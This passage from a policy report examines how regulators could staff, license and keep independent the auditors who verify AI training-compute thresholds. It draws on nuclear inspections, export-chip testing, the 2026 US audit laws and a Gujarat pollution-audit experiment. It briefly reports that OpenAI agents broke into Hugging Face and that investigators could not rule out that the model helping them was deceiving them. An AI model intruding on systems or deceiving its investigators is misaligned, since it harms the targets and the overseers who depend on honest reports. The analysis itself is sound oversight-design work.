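Physical inspections are possible now, but Ansari points out that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Nuclear inspectors use equipment to monitor sites between visits. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and over 23,000 seals. That is roughly 80 seals per inspector, using Shavit's count of inspectors.

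Similar equipment could reduce visits to data centres. If the seal on a rack is unbroken and camera footage shows that nobody removed anything, an inspector has less reason to count the chips again. Baker and colleagues note that data centres already have security cameras, which could also show whether anyone has tampered with other monitoring equipment. A regulator can also leave out hardware that could not support a large training run, as Scher and Thiergart propose.

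Someone still has to decide whether monitoring equipment can be trusted. Avellar and Grunewald looked for a camera suitable for checking exported chips and found that the kind nuclear inspectors use was not commercially available. The best ordinary model they found had a security chip and digital certificates, but they could not confirm that it attached a time and location to its footage. A hardware-security specialist would have to check this before a regulator used the camera in place of a visit.

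*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers how rival states could verify each other's AI training and use. Cankaya aims to eliminate manual inspection where possible because the system would have to screen millions of computing jobs a day. Cameras, sensors or guards would still constantly watch who enters the building and what they touch, and inspectors would examine random samples of the seals and monitoring equipment. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to rule out tampering without physically guarding the hardware.

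Automatic monitoring also produces false alarms. Cankaya explains that a mismatch in the records might come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that changed a bit in memory. Specialists would have to learn which faults are normal before the system went into use, and then investigate any mismatch they could not explain.

In the invented case, suppose cameras and seals allow the regulator to halve its visits to 25 a year, but each site needs 20 days of a specialist's time to test the equipment and investigate alarms. The total falls from 3,000 person-days to 1,900, and the number of inspectors from about 17 to 11, but specialist time rises from 750 days to 775. About half of that time would be hardware-security work, so the regulator would need about two hardware-security specialists and two training engineers. The change might still help with recruitment, because hardware-security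 specialists can come from banking, defence or chip-making as well as from AI companies.

### An estimate from other industries

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) gives a much larger figure, estimating that a public body auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the United States could need hundreds of staff. The estimate covers all kinds of AI audits and is based on evidence from other industries.

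Stein and colleagues counted the auditing staff at US public bodies and adjusted the numbers to the size of the American AI industry, which they put at $25 billion. The 1,800 people working on aviation became 600 to 900, the 1,200 on medical devices became 100 to 200, and the 40 on cybersecurity at nuclear plants became 1,250 to 2,000. In accounting and telecommunications equipment, where private auditors do most of the work, the adjusted figure was below 30. Stein and colleagues estimated that hundreds of staff are needed because they think advanced AI has more in common with aviation and nuclear power, in that the potential harm is severe, the risks are uncertain and a few companies dominate.

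The range is so wide that the estimate depends mainly on which industry AI most resembles. Adjusting for industry size is also questionable for compute audits, since an AI company could double its sales without building another data centre. Stein and colleagues call the figures rough and acknowledge that an industry's size may not determine how many audits it needs.

Their estimate includes developing audit methods, testing models and checking security, and they assume that investigating a single threat might take up to a dozen auditors. The 17 inspectors in the invented case only visit sites to check compute, so both numbers can be right. But a regulator also needs staff who are not inspectors. In aviation and medical devices, 70% to 90% of the public body's auditing staff are technical specialists. If the share were 80%, a regulator with 17 inspectors would employ about 21 people in all.

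### How many qualified people exist

No one appears to have published a count of the people who could judge whether a company's account of a frontier training run is believable. The best evidence on supply concerns people who audit safety or test models. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that there are too few skilled people to staff independent verification organisations (IVOs), the outside bodies that would audit AI developers under several US bills. One of these bills, in Massachusetts, would require yearly compliance audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk about every four months. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions involved. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs audit standards, called regular auditing "a really intensive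 ask" but did not think the problem insurmountable.

METR, a non-profit that tests what frontier models can do, is having trouble recruiting despite having money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* puts its staff at about 35 and the top salary in its job advertisements at $503,000. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the problem was talent rather than funding. METR has since secured commitments of around $71 million over six months. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a critical blog post, quotes a salary range of $402,048 to $578,583 for a cyberforensics job there.

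The evidence closest to compute audits comes from data centres that use exported American chips. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a consulting firm's paper on securing such sites, calls talent "the binding constraint". It says people who understand export compliance, AI security, cloud systems and dealing with regulators are scarce worldwide, and that a large AI project starting from scratch would need 12 to 36 months to set up full assurance and begin verified operation.

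Alvarez & Marsal sells this expertise, so it benefits if clients believe such people are hard to find. The paper recommends giving outside consultants a permanent role and discloses that the firm is the US-approved security consultant for a supercomputer at KAUST, a Saudi university. The paper's claim is also mainly about staffing a secure data centre, and its list of scarce skills omits training large models. The claim is therefore useful evidence about hardware-security and compliance staff, but little evidence about the engineers who would judge utilisation.

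Safety auditors are not automatically qualified for these posts. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching every role in the development team. A compute audit involves fewer roles than a full safety audit, so a team of four is plausible, but one member still has to know how to run large training jobs.

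Safety audits will also need people with that experience. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California passed laws in September to set standards for IVOs and create a registry of evaluators, and that nearly 30 countries have supported a statement calling for independent evaluations. A compute regulator might need only four or five training engineers, but it will have to compete with safety auditors and other employers to hire them.

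### Whether access or money is the real limit

Not everyone thinks the main problem is a shortage of people. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "to a degree, the problem, as always, is money" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026, reprinted by Formosa Deportiva). He argued that evaluators need a viable business model and that nobody has settled who will pay them.

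This is probably true for some organisations. AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14 in January, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. But METR raised its money and still struggled to fill its posts. It may be a demanding employer, and a high enough salary would presumably attract more people from AI companies. Five engineers at the top of METR's advertised range would cost a compute regulator about $2.9 million a year in salaries. A national government can afford that if its pay rules allow it, but it would still have to find five suitable people who want the job.

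The case that access is the constraint is stronger. OpenAI agreed in November to let four outside organisations assess its models, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve team members and choose which employees they speak to. According to thezvi, Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Adding assessors would not solve either problem.

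Anthropic has given outsiders more access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company computers, office space and the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. The company still withholds details of its models' architecture. An inspector would need those details to calculate training compute from a model's design, though they may matter little to someone studying the model's behaviour.

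Access to people matters too. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. Interviews help only if employees feel free to talk. Formosa Deportiva reports that two people OpenAI dismissed in the autumn said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

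Access is the first obstacle to compute audits, but a legislature could remove it by giving inspectors the right to enter sites, see records and interview engineers. The main limit would then be the shortage of qualified people, which no law can fix as quickly. Poor access also makes the shortage worse. If every team in the invented case spent five of its 15 days waiting for documents, the regulator would lose 250 days of its training engineers' time a year, which is more than a single engineer can supply.

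### Training more inspectors

Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) reported the launch of an association that planned a code of conduct, training courses and eventually a certificate. It focused on auditing algorithms, such as those employers use in hiring, rather than compute. Three years later, Irwin found people in the field still warning about a shortage of auditors and suggested that training enough of them may take longer than many expect.

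A compute regulator could train some of its staff fairly quickly. People who already work in data centres could learn to check serial numbers, seals, cables and meters from a course and a few supervised visits. Engineers would take longer to train because they need experience of real training runs. The regulator could give recruits some of this experience by letting them run jobs on the equipment it uses to repeat parts of declared training runs. These jobs would be much smaller than the runs at the companies they inspect, so recruits would still need to learn from experienced colleagues.

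Training inspectors takes up time that the regulator is already short of. Suppose each of the five engineers in the invented case takes on a trainee and spends a fifth of the year teaching. They can then cover only 48 visits instead of 60, two fewer than the 50 planned. The teaching is worthwhile if most of the trainees stay, but a regulator that waits until its engineers have no spare time will find it hard to begin.

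Stein and colleagues suggest covering the gap with a pool of accredited experts from universities and private companies, contracted in advance so that a regulator can call on them quickly. This would be particularly useful for urgent visits. Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that a federal bill she is preparing would have the government do some of the auditing while IVOs build capacity.

### Using AI to save expert time

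AI tools could help sooner than training more people, particularly with records. Christina Ho, a former member of the US board that oversees company auditors, now works for an accounting firm that uses AI to test every transaction instead of a sample. In The Daily Upside's *Christina Ho Has Questions About Your Audit Bill*, she says the firm charges 25% less than traditional ones, though she has a business interest in the method. The same approach should work for scheduler records. Software could read all 10,000 entries at a site, match restarts to their jobs, and pass perhaps 50 unusual cases to an engineer. If this cut the engineer's share of each visit from 15 days to nine, the invented regulator would need 2.5 training engineers instead of 4.2.

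Ho also worries that AI tools will invent things and that auditors will accept the results too readily. The investigators of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, said the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details, according to Mother Jones. Later models may do better, and compute records are easier to check than an account of why a group of agents behaved as it did. If a tool reports that a job used 4,000 chips for 31 hours, an inspector can look up the entry and compare it with the power meter. A person who understands training still has to decide whether the job counts towards the legal total.

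A compute inspector should also avoid analysing a company's records with that company's own model. According to Ottenheimer, the Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 of credits donated by OpenAI for one of the models involved in the incident, and the investigators acknowledged they could not rule out that the model was deceiving them. It is safer to use another developer's model on a computer the regulator controls, and to have an engineer check a random sample of the entries that the model did not flag.

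## Authorise external auditors

A regulator that cannot hire enough inspectors can license outside bodies to do some of the checks. It has to define the audit, test applicants' competence, license them, get them access to the data centres, supervise their work, and suspend or remove those who do it badly. No government appears to have done this for a compute threshold. The two nearest cases, both from US export controls, are a security consultant at a Saudi supercomputer and laboratories that test chips bound for China.

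### The security consultant at KAUST

King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) runs a supercomputer, Shaheen III, part of which uses AI chips supplied under a US export licence. The US Commerce Department approved Alvarez & Marsal as third-party security consultant for that part. According to the firm's own paper, the controls there come directly from the licence conditions. KAUST already had a committee overseeing research on its computers, and it extended that oversight to cover AI models, the screening of users' purposes and the handling of data.

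The paper then describes what independent verification of a large AI site should cover in general, including who can use the system, which projects they may run, whether every chip on the inventory is still there, where trained models go, and whether staff and owners have worrying foreign ties. The exact list of checks at KAUST is not public.

Public accounts also omit who selected the firm and who pays it. The paper lists hiring a third party among the largest costs of such a programme, which suggests that the operator normally pays. It also calls for verifiers to monitor continuously, escalate problems and report in a form the government has validated, so the Commerce Department is presumably the main reader of the KAUST reports. US law generally keeps export-licence files confidential, and outsiders cannot see the licence conditions or the firm's findings. The department has disclosed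 just as little about two larger approvals in the Gulf. In January 2026 the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, urged it to publish the "rigorous security and reporting requirements" it had set for chip sales to G42 of the United Arab Emirates and HUMAIN of Saudi Arabia.

The consultant's job is to keep unapproved users off the chips. It does not verify a training-compute threshold, and an approved user could do a training run of any size without breaking an access rule. Still, someone in this position would be well placed to confirm a chip count or collect scheduler records for a compute regulator.

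The KAUST case is weak evidence that outside verification works. Alvarez & Marsal offer it as one of two successes, and the same team helped design the other, a G42 system, while at a different firm. They leave open accreditation, conflict-of-interest rules, liability and the risk of relying on too few providers, which are most of the issues a licensing authority would have to settle.

### Laboratories that test exported chips

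The US Bureau of Industry and Security requires an outside laboratory to test some AI chips before they are shipped from the United States to China or Macau. This requirement is part of its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which covers chips such as Nvidia's H200 and less powerful ones. Under the rule, the bureau began in January 2026 to judge some export applications case by case, where it had previously presumed it would refuse them. The laboratory must confirm that the chips perform no better than the exporter claimed, by checking their processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of their connections to other chips. It can test a representative sample of its own choosing.

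To be eligible, a laboratory must:

- have its headquarters in the United States, and not be under the control of a company based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China;
- do the testing in the United States;
- own no stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the sale, and gain nothing from the export except its testing fee;
- have the expertise to check the specifications.

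The rule has no application form, examination or advance licence. The exporter finds a laboratory that meets the conditions, gives BIS its name and address, and passes on its certificate. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Every exporter using that laboratory then loses the case-by-case review until it chooses another.

BIS could set this up quickly because the test is narrow. The laboratory only measures a chip against its written specification. But BIS receives the results through the exporter, and the rule does not require the laboratory to tell BIS when chips fail, so an exporter could try again at another laboratory.

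These laboratories check how fast a chip can work, one of the numbers used in compute accounting. They never see how the buyer uses the chip, so they do not verify a training-compute threshold either.

### The AI audit laws of 2026

American legislators spent much of 2026 writing rules for auditors who examine AI developers' safety practices and legal compliance, but none of the measures in the table requires an auditor to check a training-compute figure.

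| Measure | Status | Who may audit | What the audit covers | Role of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Bodies that the state designates as IVOs | Risks of AI systems, and controls needed to comply with state law | None |
| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026; ban on unregistered auditors from 1 January 2029 | Registered people and firms | Controls needed to comply with state law | None |
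| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; audits from 2028 | An independent third party hired by the developer | The developer's compliance | Decides which developers the law covers |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted; study due by 1 November 2026 | Nobody yet | The study concerns standards for preventing injury and property damage | None |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill, introduced July 2026 | A qualified third party for one audit, a licensed IVO for another | Compliance with the developer's own framework; adequacy of its risk controls | Decides which developers the law covers |

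California has two complementary laws. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria for designating IVOs. The agency must consider whether an applicant has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and can reach conclusions free of the audited company's control. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. The second, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires AI auditors to join a public registry. Each auditor submits its business details, any certifications, its standard procedure and a description of up to 500 words, and the state publishes them with a notice that this is not an endorsement. Registration does not test an auditor's skill, but the law requires the members of each audit team to have the necessary knowledge between them.

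California will deem licensed accountants, unlike other auditors, to meet the law's independence and competence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the state's Board of Accountancy will investigate complaints against them. This is reasonable for an audit of internal controls. In a compute audit, it would mean judging an accounting firm's knowledge of utilisation by accountancy standards and relying on an accountancy board to investigate if the firm knew too little.

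A firm that audits compute in California may fall under AB 1405, even though the law never mentions such audits. SB 53's duties begin at 10^26 operations, so a developer's system for counting operations is arguably a control it needs in order to comply with state law. If the agency interprets AB 1405's definition to include that system, anyone auditing it after 2028 will have to register.

Registration could also be expensive. *AB 1405* (2025), the California Senate Appropriations Committee's fiscal analysis of an earlier version of the bill, reports that the agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law lets the agency charge fees up to the cost of running the scheme. If 50 registered auditors had to cover $5 million, each would owe $100,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford more easily than four engineers who had just left an AI company.

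According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 in committee, arguing that a registry was premature without objective standards for judging auditors. SB 813 partly addresses this concern, since its criteria are due a year before the registry. But an auditor can register without being a designated IVO, so customers will find designated and undesignated firms on the same list.

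Illinois will require audits before it has a list of approved auditors, while California is preparing a list without requiring frontier developers to use anyone on it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as the first in the country to require yearly independent compliance audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer must hire the auditor. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most operational duties apply by 2028, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026). Its threshold of 10^26 operations counts the original training run and any material modifications to an earlier model, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

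Virginia has only commissioned a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) directs the commission to study whether a framework for IVOs is feasible, what it would cost and, if the commission favours one, whether a state agency could license IVOs. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that worked on the Illinois and California measures, expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned.

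The Transparency Coalition's late-October article lists only California, Illinois and Virginia as having enacted such measures this year, so the Massachusetts bill for yearly audits was still a proposal then. In July, New York legislators introduced a bill on third-party verification, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Two members of Congress from different parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the bill came out of a broader proposal. By October it was still waiting for a committee vote, which Democratic representative Ted Lieu had called for, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

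The *FRONTIER Act* bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has the most developed licensing scheme of these measures. It would require a yearly compliance audit of developers that have trained a model above 10^26 operations, earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also face assessments by independent verification organisations (IVOs) licensed by the Commerce Department. Each IVO applying for a licence would submit a plan setting out its methods, subcontractors and staff qualifications, and expert panels would advise on whether to license it. The department would have 180 days after the law passed to write the detailed rules.

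Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and campaigns for the IVO idea, welcomed the bill because competing verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for Congress. This would also be useful for compute, since chips and training methods change quickly, but it requires enough verifiers to compete.

### Setting up a licence for compute auditors

A licence for compute auditors should first specify what the auditor must find out. An earlier draft of SB 813, described in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*, defined one kind of audit as checking whether an AI system complied with state law. The final version refers instead to the internal controls needed for compliance. A compute auditor could confirm that a company has a sound method for counting operations, or could work out the number independently. Checking the method is cheaper, but a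 company with a sound method can still leave a cluster out of its count. The regulator should ask for the auditor's own estimate, with a margin of error, and a conclusion that the total is above the threshold, below it or too close to tell.

Companies may buy the cheapest audit that satisfies the law. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement. For compute audits, the regulator can set a demanding minimum by specifying how many scheduler entries to sample, when to re-run part of the training, and how to treat repeated operations.

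None of the laws sets an examination for auditors. They require "sufficient technical expertise" or something similar and let an agency or the auditor decide who has it. A compute regulator could do better, because it can make test cases with known answers. It could rent a cluster for a week, train a few small models, and plant errors in the records, such as a missing job, an inflated failure rate, or a total that leaves out reinforcement learning. Applicants would have to find the errors and estimate the true total.

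The regulator must choose whether to license firms or individuals. A firm can carry insurance, protect confidential files and keep working when someone is ill, but the skill that matters most may belong to one employee. AB 1405 gives a registered auditor 90 days to report a change in its details, and a firm that had lost its only training engineer could finish about four 15-day visits in that time. The regulator would do better to license the firm and also name the individuals who may sign its conclusions on utilisation. The licence for that work would lapse on the day the last of them leaves. The regulator should also compare those names across firms, because ten licensed firms add little capacity if they all list the same five engineers as subcontractors.

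A licensed auditor can't carry out an on-site audit if the developer can refuse entry. CalMatters' text of AB 1405 requires an auditor to report any material gaps in the access it received, but readers of that report learn only that the audit was incomplete. For compute audits, the law should give licensed auditors the same rights as the regulator's staff to enter sites, copy records and question engineers. These rights should also apply to cloud companies that rent chips to the developer, since those companies may have no contract with the auditor.

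The auditor should send its report directly to the regulator. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the audited company, and the chip-testing rule has the exporter submit the laboratory's certificate. Both arrangements let the company dispute an unwelcome result, or replace the auditor, before the government sees anything. The regulator also needs the calculations and a sample of the underlying records to compare how different audit firms treat similar cases. If one firm routinely accepts 20% utilisation and the others expect 40%, the regulator should find out why. California's laws offer other useful tools, including yearly reports from IVOs on their methods and funding, ten years of record-keeping, a public channel for complaints, and protection for auditors' employees who report misconduct.

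The measures differ most in their rules for removing an auditor. BIS can disqualify a laboratory without giving a reason. Under AB 1405, California must give written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to revoke an IVO's licence if, among other things, models it had verified turned out to have inadequate risk controls. This would not apply if the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

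Revoking an auditor's licence causes problems when auditors are scarce. If four firms share 50 visits a year equally, revoking one licence leaves 12 or 13 visits without an auditor. Firms that know they are hard to replace may expect leniency, and a regulator that must revoke a licence after a particular finding may avoid making that finding. For compute audits, the regulator could suspend a firm from new work at once, hold a hearing within weeks, and let the firm continue with tasks that are not in doubt, such as counting chips if its error was in judging utilisation.

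### Shortages of medical-device and defence assessors

Two schemes outside AI show what happens when a law requires audits before there are enough auditors. In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies must approve most medium- and high-risk medical devices before companies can sell them. A 2017 regulation tightened the requirements and made every notified body reapply for authorisation. When the regulation took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, about 20 bodies had qualified, compared with more than 50 under the old rules.

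By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new regulation, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. More than 20,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024. When the European Commission proposed an extension in January 2023, it counted 36 notified bodies and expected them to have issued only about 7,000 new certificates by the deadline. Manufacturers were partly responsible, since many applied late or sent incomplete files.

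The EU responded in March 2023 by extending the deadline to the end of 2027 for the highest-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the others, provided manufacturers applied by May 2024. It also lengthened the interval between full reassessments of the notified bodies to five years, which freed staff for certification but reduced supervision of those bodies.

The US Defense Department had similar trouble with its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether military suppliers protect sensitive information. The original 2020 plan would have required around 300,000 companies to get outside certification. Assessment firms had to pass a government cybersecurity inspection before they could certify others, and none qualified until mid-2021. That November the department suspended the plan and decided that companies holding only basic contract information could assess themselves.

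The revised scheme still needs many assessors. The department's 2024 rule estimated that 76,598 companies would eventually need an outside assessment every three years. About 80 firms were authorised to do them when the requirements began to appear in contracts in November 2025. If that number stayed the same, each firm would have to complete more than 300 assessments a year, or more than one every working day. The department phased the requirements in over three years and scheduled the main wave of outside assessments to begin on 10 November 2026.

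A compute regulator's workload could outgrow its supply of auditors, even though it will never have 76,598 companies to check. The research group Epoch AI has projected about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If each model needed one audit that took 15 days of a training engineer's time, and each engineer had 180 days a year for audits, auditing 30 models in a year would take two or three engineers, and auditing 200 would take about 17. A licensing scheme that worked well at first could therefore have a backlog within three years, unless the threshold rose or auditors left the clear cases to technicians.

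AB 1405 gives California until 1 January 2029 to open its registry, and bans unregistered auditors from the same day. If the registry opens on that date, nobody will be able to register before the ban begins. The law protects audits that other statutes already require by then, but a new compute audit might not be covered. A compute law could instead make audits compulsory a year after the regulator has licensed a set number of teams, starting with the declarations closest to a threshold.

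### Strict entry tests or provisional licences

A strict entry test helps prevent bad audits, which can be worse than none because they give false declarations official support. But it also excludes some people who would have done the job well. Suppose the regulator's practical test has 20 planted errors, and that a good auditor finds 90% of such errors on average, a mediocre one 70% and a poor one 50%.

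| Errors an applicant must find to pass | Good auditors who pass | Mediocre auditors who pass | Poor auditors who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 99% | 42% | 2% |
| 18 of 20 | 68% | 4% | Almost none |

With the lower pass mark, the regulator licenses nearly all the good auditors but also many mediocre ones. The higher mark keeps out the mediocre ones but also fails a third of the good ones. With hundreds of applicants, the regulator could choose the higher mark and let those who fail resit the test. With only eight good applicants, it would expect to lose two or three of them, possibly for months, and they might take other jobs. A longer test would separate the two groups better but take more time to prepare.

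Applicants can also start with a provisional licence, and CMMC has used several versions of this approach. Its accreditation body trained provisional assessors in 2020, before the permanent qualification existed. Later, assessment firms inspected volunteer companies while government assessors watched. Under the 2024 rule, a newly authorised firm can begin work at once but must gain full international accreditation within 27 months. These arrangements let assessors learn on real cases, which is particularly valuable for compute audits because assessors have few other places to practise.

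Supervision also lets scarce engineers cover more visits. If a fully licensed engineer spends five days reviewing a provisional team's work instead of 15 days on the visit, 180 days of engineer time cover 36 visits instead of 12. The engineer will miss some things that would have been obvious on site, so this suits straightforward cases best.

Provisional licences risk becoming permanent. A regulator that depends on provisional auditors will find it hard to dismiss those who fail to qualify on time, much as the EU found it hard to let old device certificates expire. The FRONTIER Act would avoid this by having no provisional stage, at least in its main licensing provisions, and requiring every applicant to show independence from the AI industry. Few people who have trained frontier models could easily show that, so a compute regulator that copied the test might license very few auditors.

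For compute audits, the regulator could decide by task whether an auditor needs a full licence. A mistake in a chip count is easy to find and correct, so provisional auditors could count chips, check seals and export scheduler records after a short test. They could also handle declarations so far from any threshold that no plausible utilisation figure would move them across it. Judging utilisation near a threshold should require the full licence from the start, even if some declarations have to wait. A company can challenge such a judgement in court, and the regulator would struggle to defend one signed by an auditor who was not yet fully licensed.

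## Keep authorised auditors independent of the companies they inspect

A licensed auditor may know how to judge a training run but still have reasons to be lenient. The inspected company may have chosen the auditor, may pay the fee or buy other services from the same firm, or may be an attractive future employer. Nobody has measured how much such ties distort compute audits, so the best evidence comes from pollution control and finance.

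### How a tie affects a finding

A company's freedom to choose its auditor can distort the result even if every auditor is honest. The hypothetical cluster of 50,000 chips passes the 10^26 FLOP threshold at about 23% utilisation. Suppose the true figure is 25%, and each of four licensed firms has a 20% chance of estimating that the run stayed below the threshold. If the regulator picks the firm at random, the company has a 20% chance of being wrongly cleared. If the company can sound out all four firms before hiring one, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one would clear it is 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%. The company would then hire the firm with the low estimate, and the other three would learn that their higher estimates lost them the contract.

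A low fee can also weaken an audit, even when the fee doesn't depend on the finding. In the invented case, a visit by a team of four takes 60 person-days, which would cost $120,000 at $2,000 a day. A firm that offers to do it for $40,000 can pay for only 20 person-days, so it will probably have to accept the company's totals without sampling the records behind them.

Consulting creates a different problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of an evaluator that helped design the safety controls it later reviews. In a compute audit, the equivalent would be a firm that built the developer's system for counting operations and then had to report a fault in it. Desai runs an audit firm that sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in stricter rules about who qualifies. Still, she correctly points out that the White House accord of September 2026, in which AI companies agreed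 to bring in outside assessors, does not define independence or specify how to handle conflicts of interest.

An engineer who hopes to work for the company also has a reason to avoid annoying it. An outside body that needs the company's permission to return, as METR does at Anthropic, has the same reason. Brundage and colleagues warn that safety evaluators may soften their conclusions to keep their access to future models. A legal right of entry would remove that pressure from compute auditors, but those who hope to be hired by the company would still have a reason to avoid annoying it.

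### The pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the strongest evidence on auditors' incentives, from a two-year field experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire and pay an outside auditor. The auditor visited in three seasons each year, measured pollution in the air and waste water, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

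Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, although the scheme's written rules looked strict. Audit teams needed specified scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, roughly $480 at the time, when a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

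The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the industrial regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new scheme for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old scheme | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it negotiated | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
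| Back-checks | None as part of the scheme | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate quarter of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 52,500 for the most accurate half |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old scheme, so the researchers could compare false reporting in the two groups. The old scheme's auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke and that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

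The new scheme reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Better auditors joining the scheme does not fully explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both schemes at once and reported higher pollution at plants under the new scheme than at their other plants. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still put 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

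About six months after the last audits, factories under the new scheme were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. It came mainly from less water pollution at the dirtiest plants. A few extremely high readings under the old scheme account for part of the difference, and limiting their influence cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

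Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator used its powers. It seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for slightly exceeding a limit, but did so in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest report. A compute regulator that ignored small excesses over a threshold could likewise expect accurate audits to change little near the threshold, where it would spend most of its experts' time.

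The researchers tentatively estimated that the new scheme cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits. Gujarat reformed its audits statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who inspects a plant, and the plants pay a fixed fee.

### Why the parts are hard to separate

The new scheme combined random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks at every plant it covered, and added bonuses at all of them in the second year. The sample was too small to test each measure separately, so the experiment does not show that random assignment alone would cut false reports by 80%.

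Duflo and colleagues also think the measures depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could pocket a higher fee or share it with the factory. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would attract clients even if auditors were sometimes caught. An auditor assigned at random would still skip measurements if the fee did not cover them.

The evidence on two of the measures is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under the new scheme rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, relative to the other plants and to earlier trends, but the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else could have contributed. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old scheme, probably because they realised someone might check those too.

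Under the old scheme, companies could not keep the same auditor for more than three years, but auditors still falsified reports. Compulsory rotation is therefore a weak safeguard when the inspected company chooses each new auditor.

### What changes with a handful of AI companies

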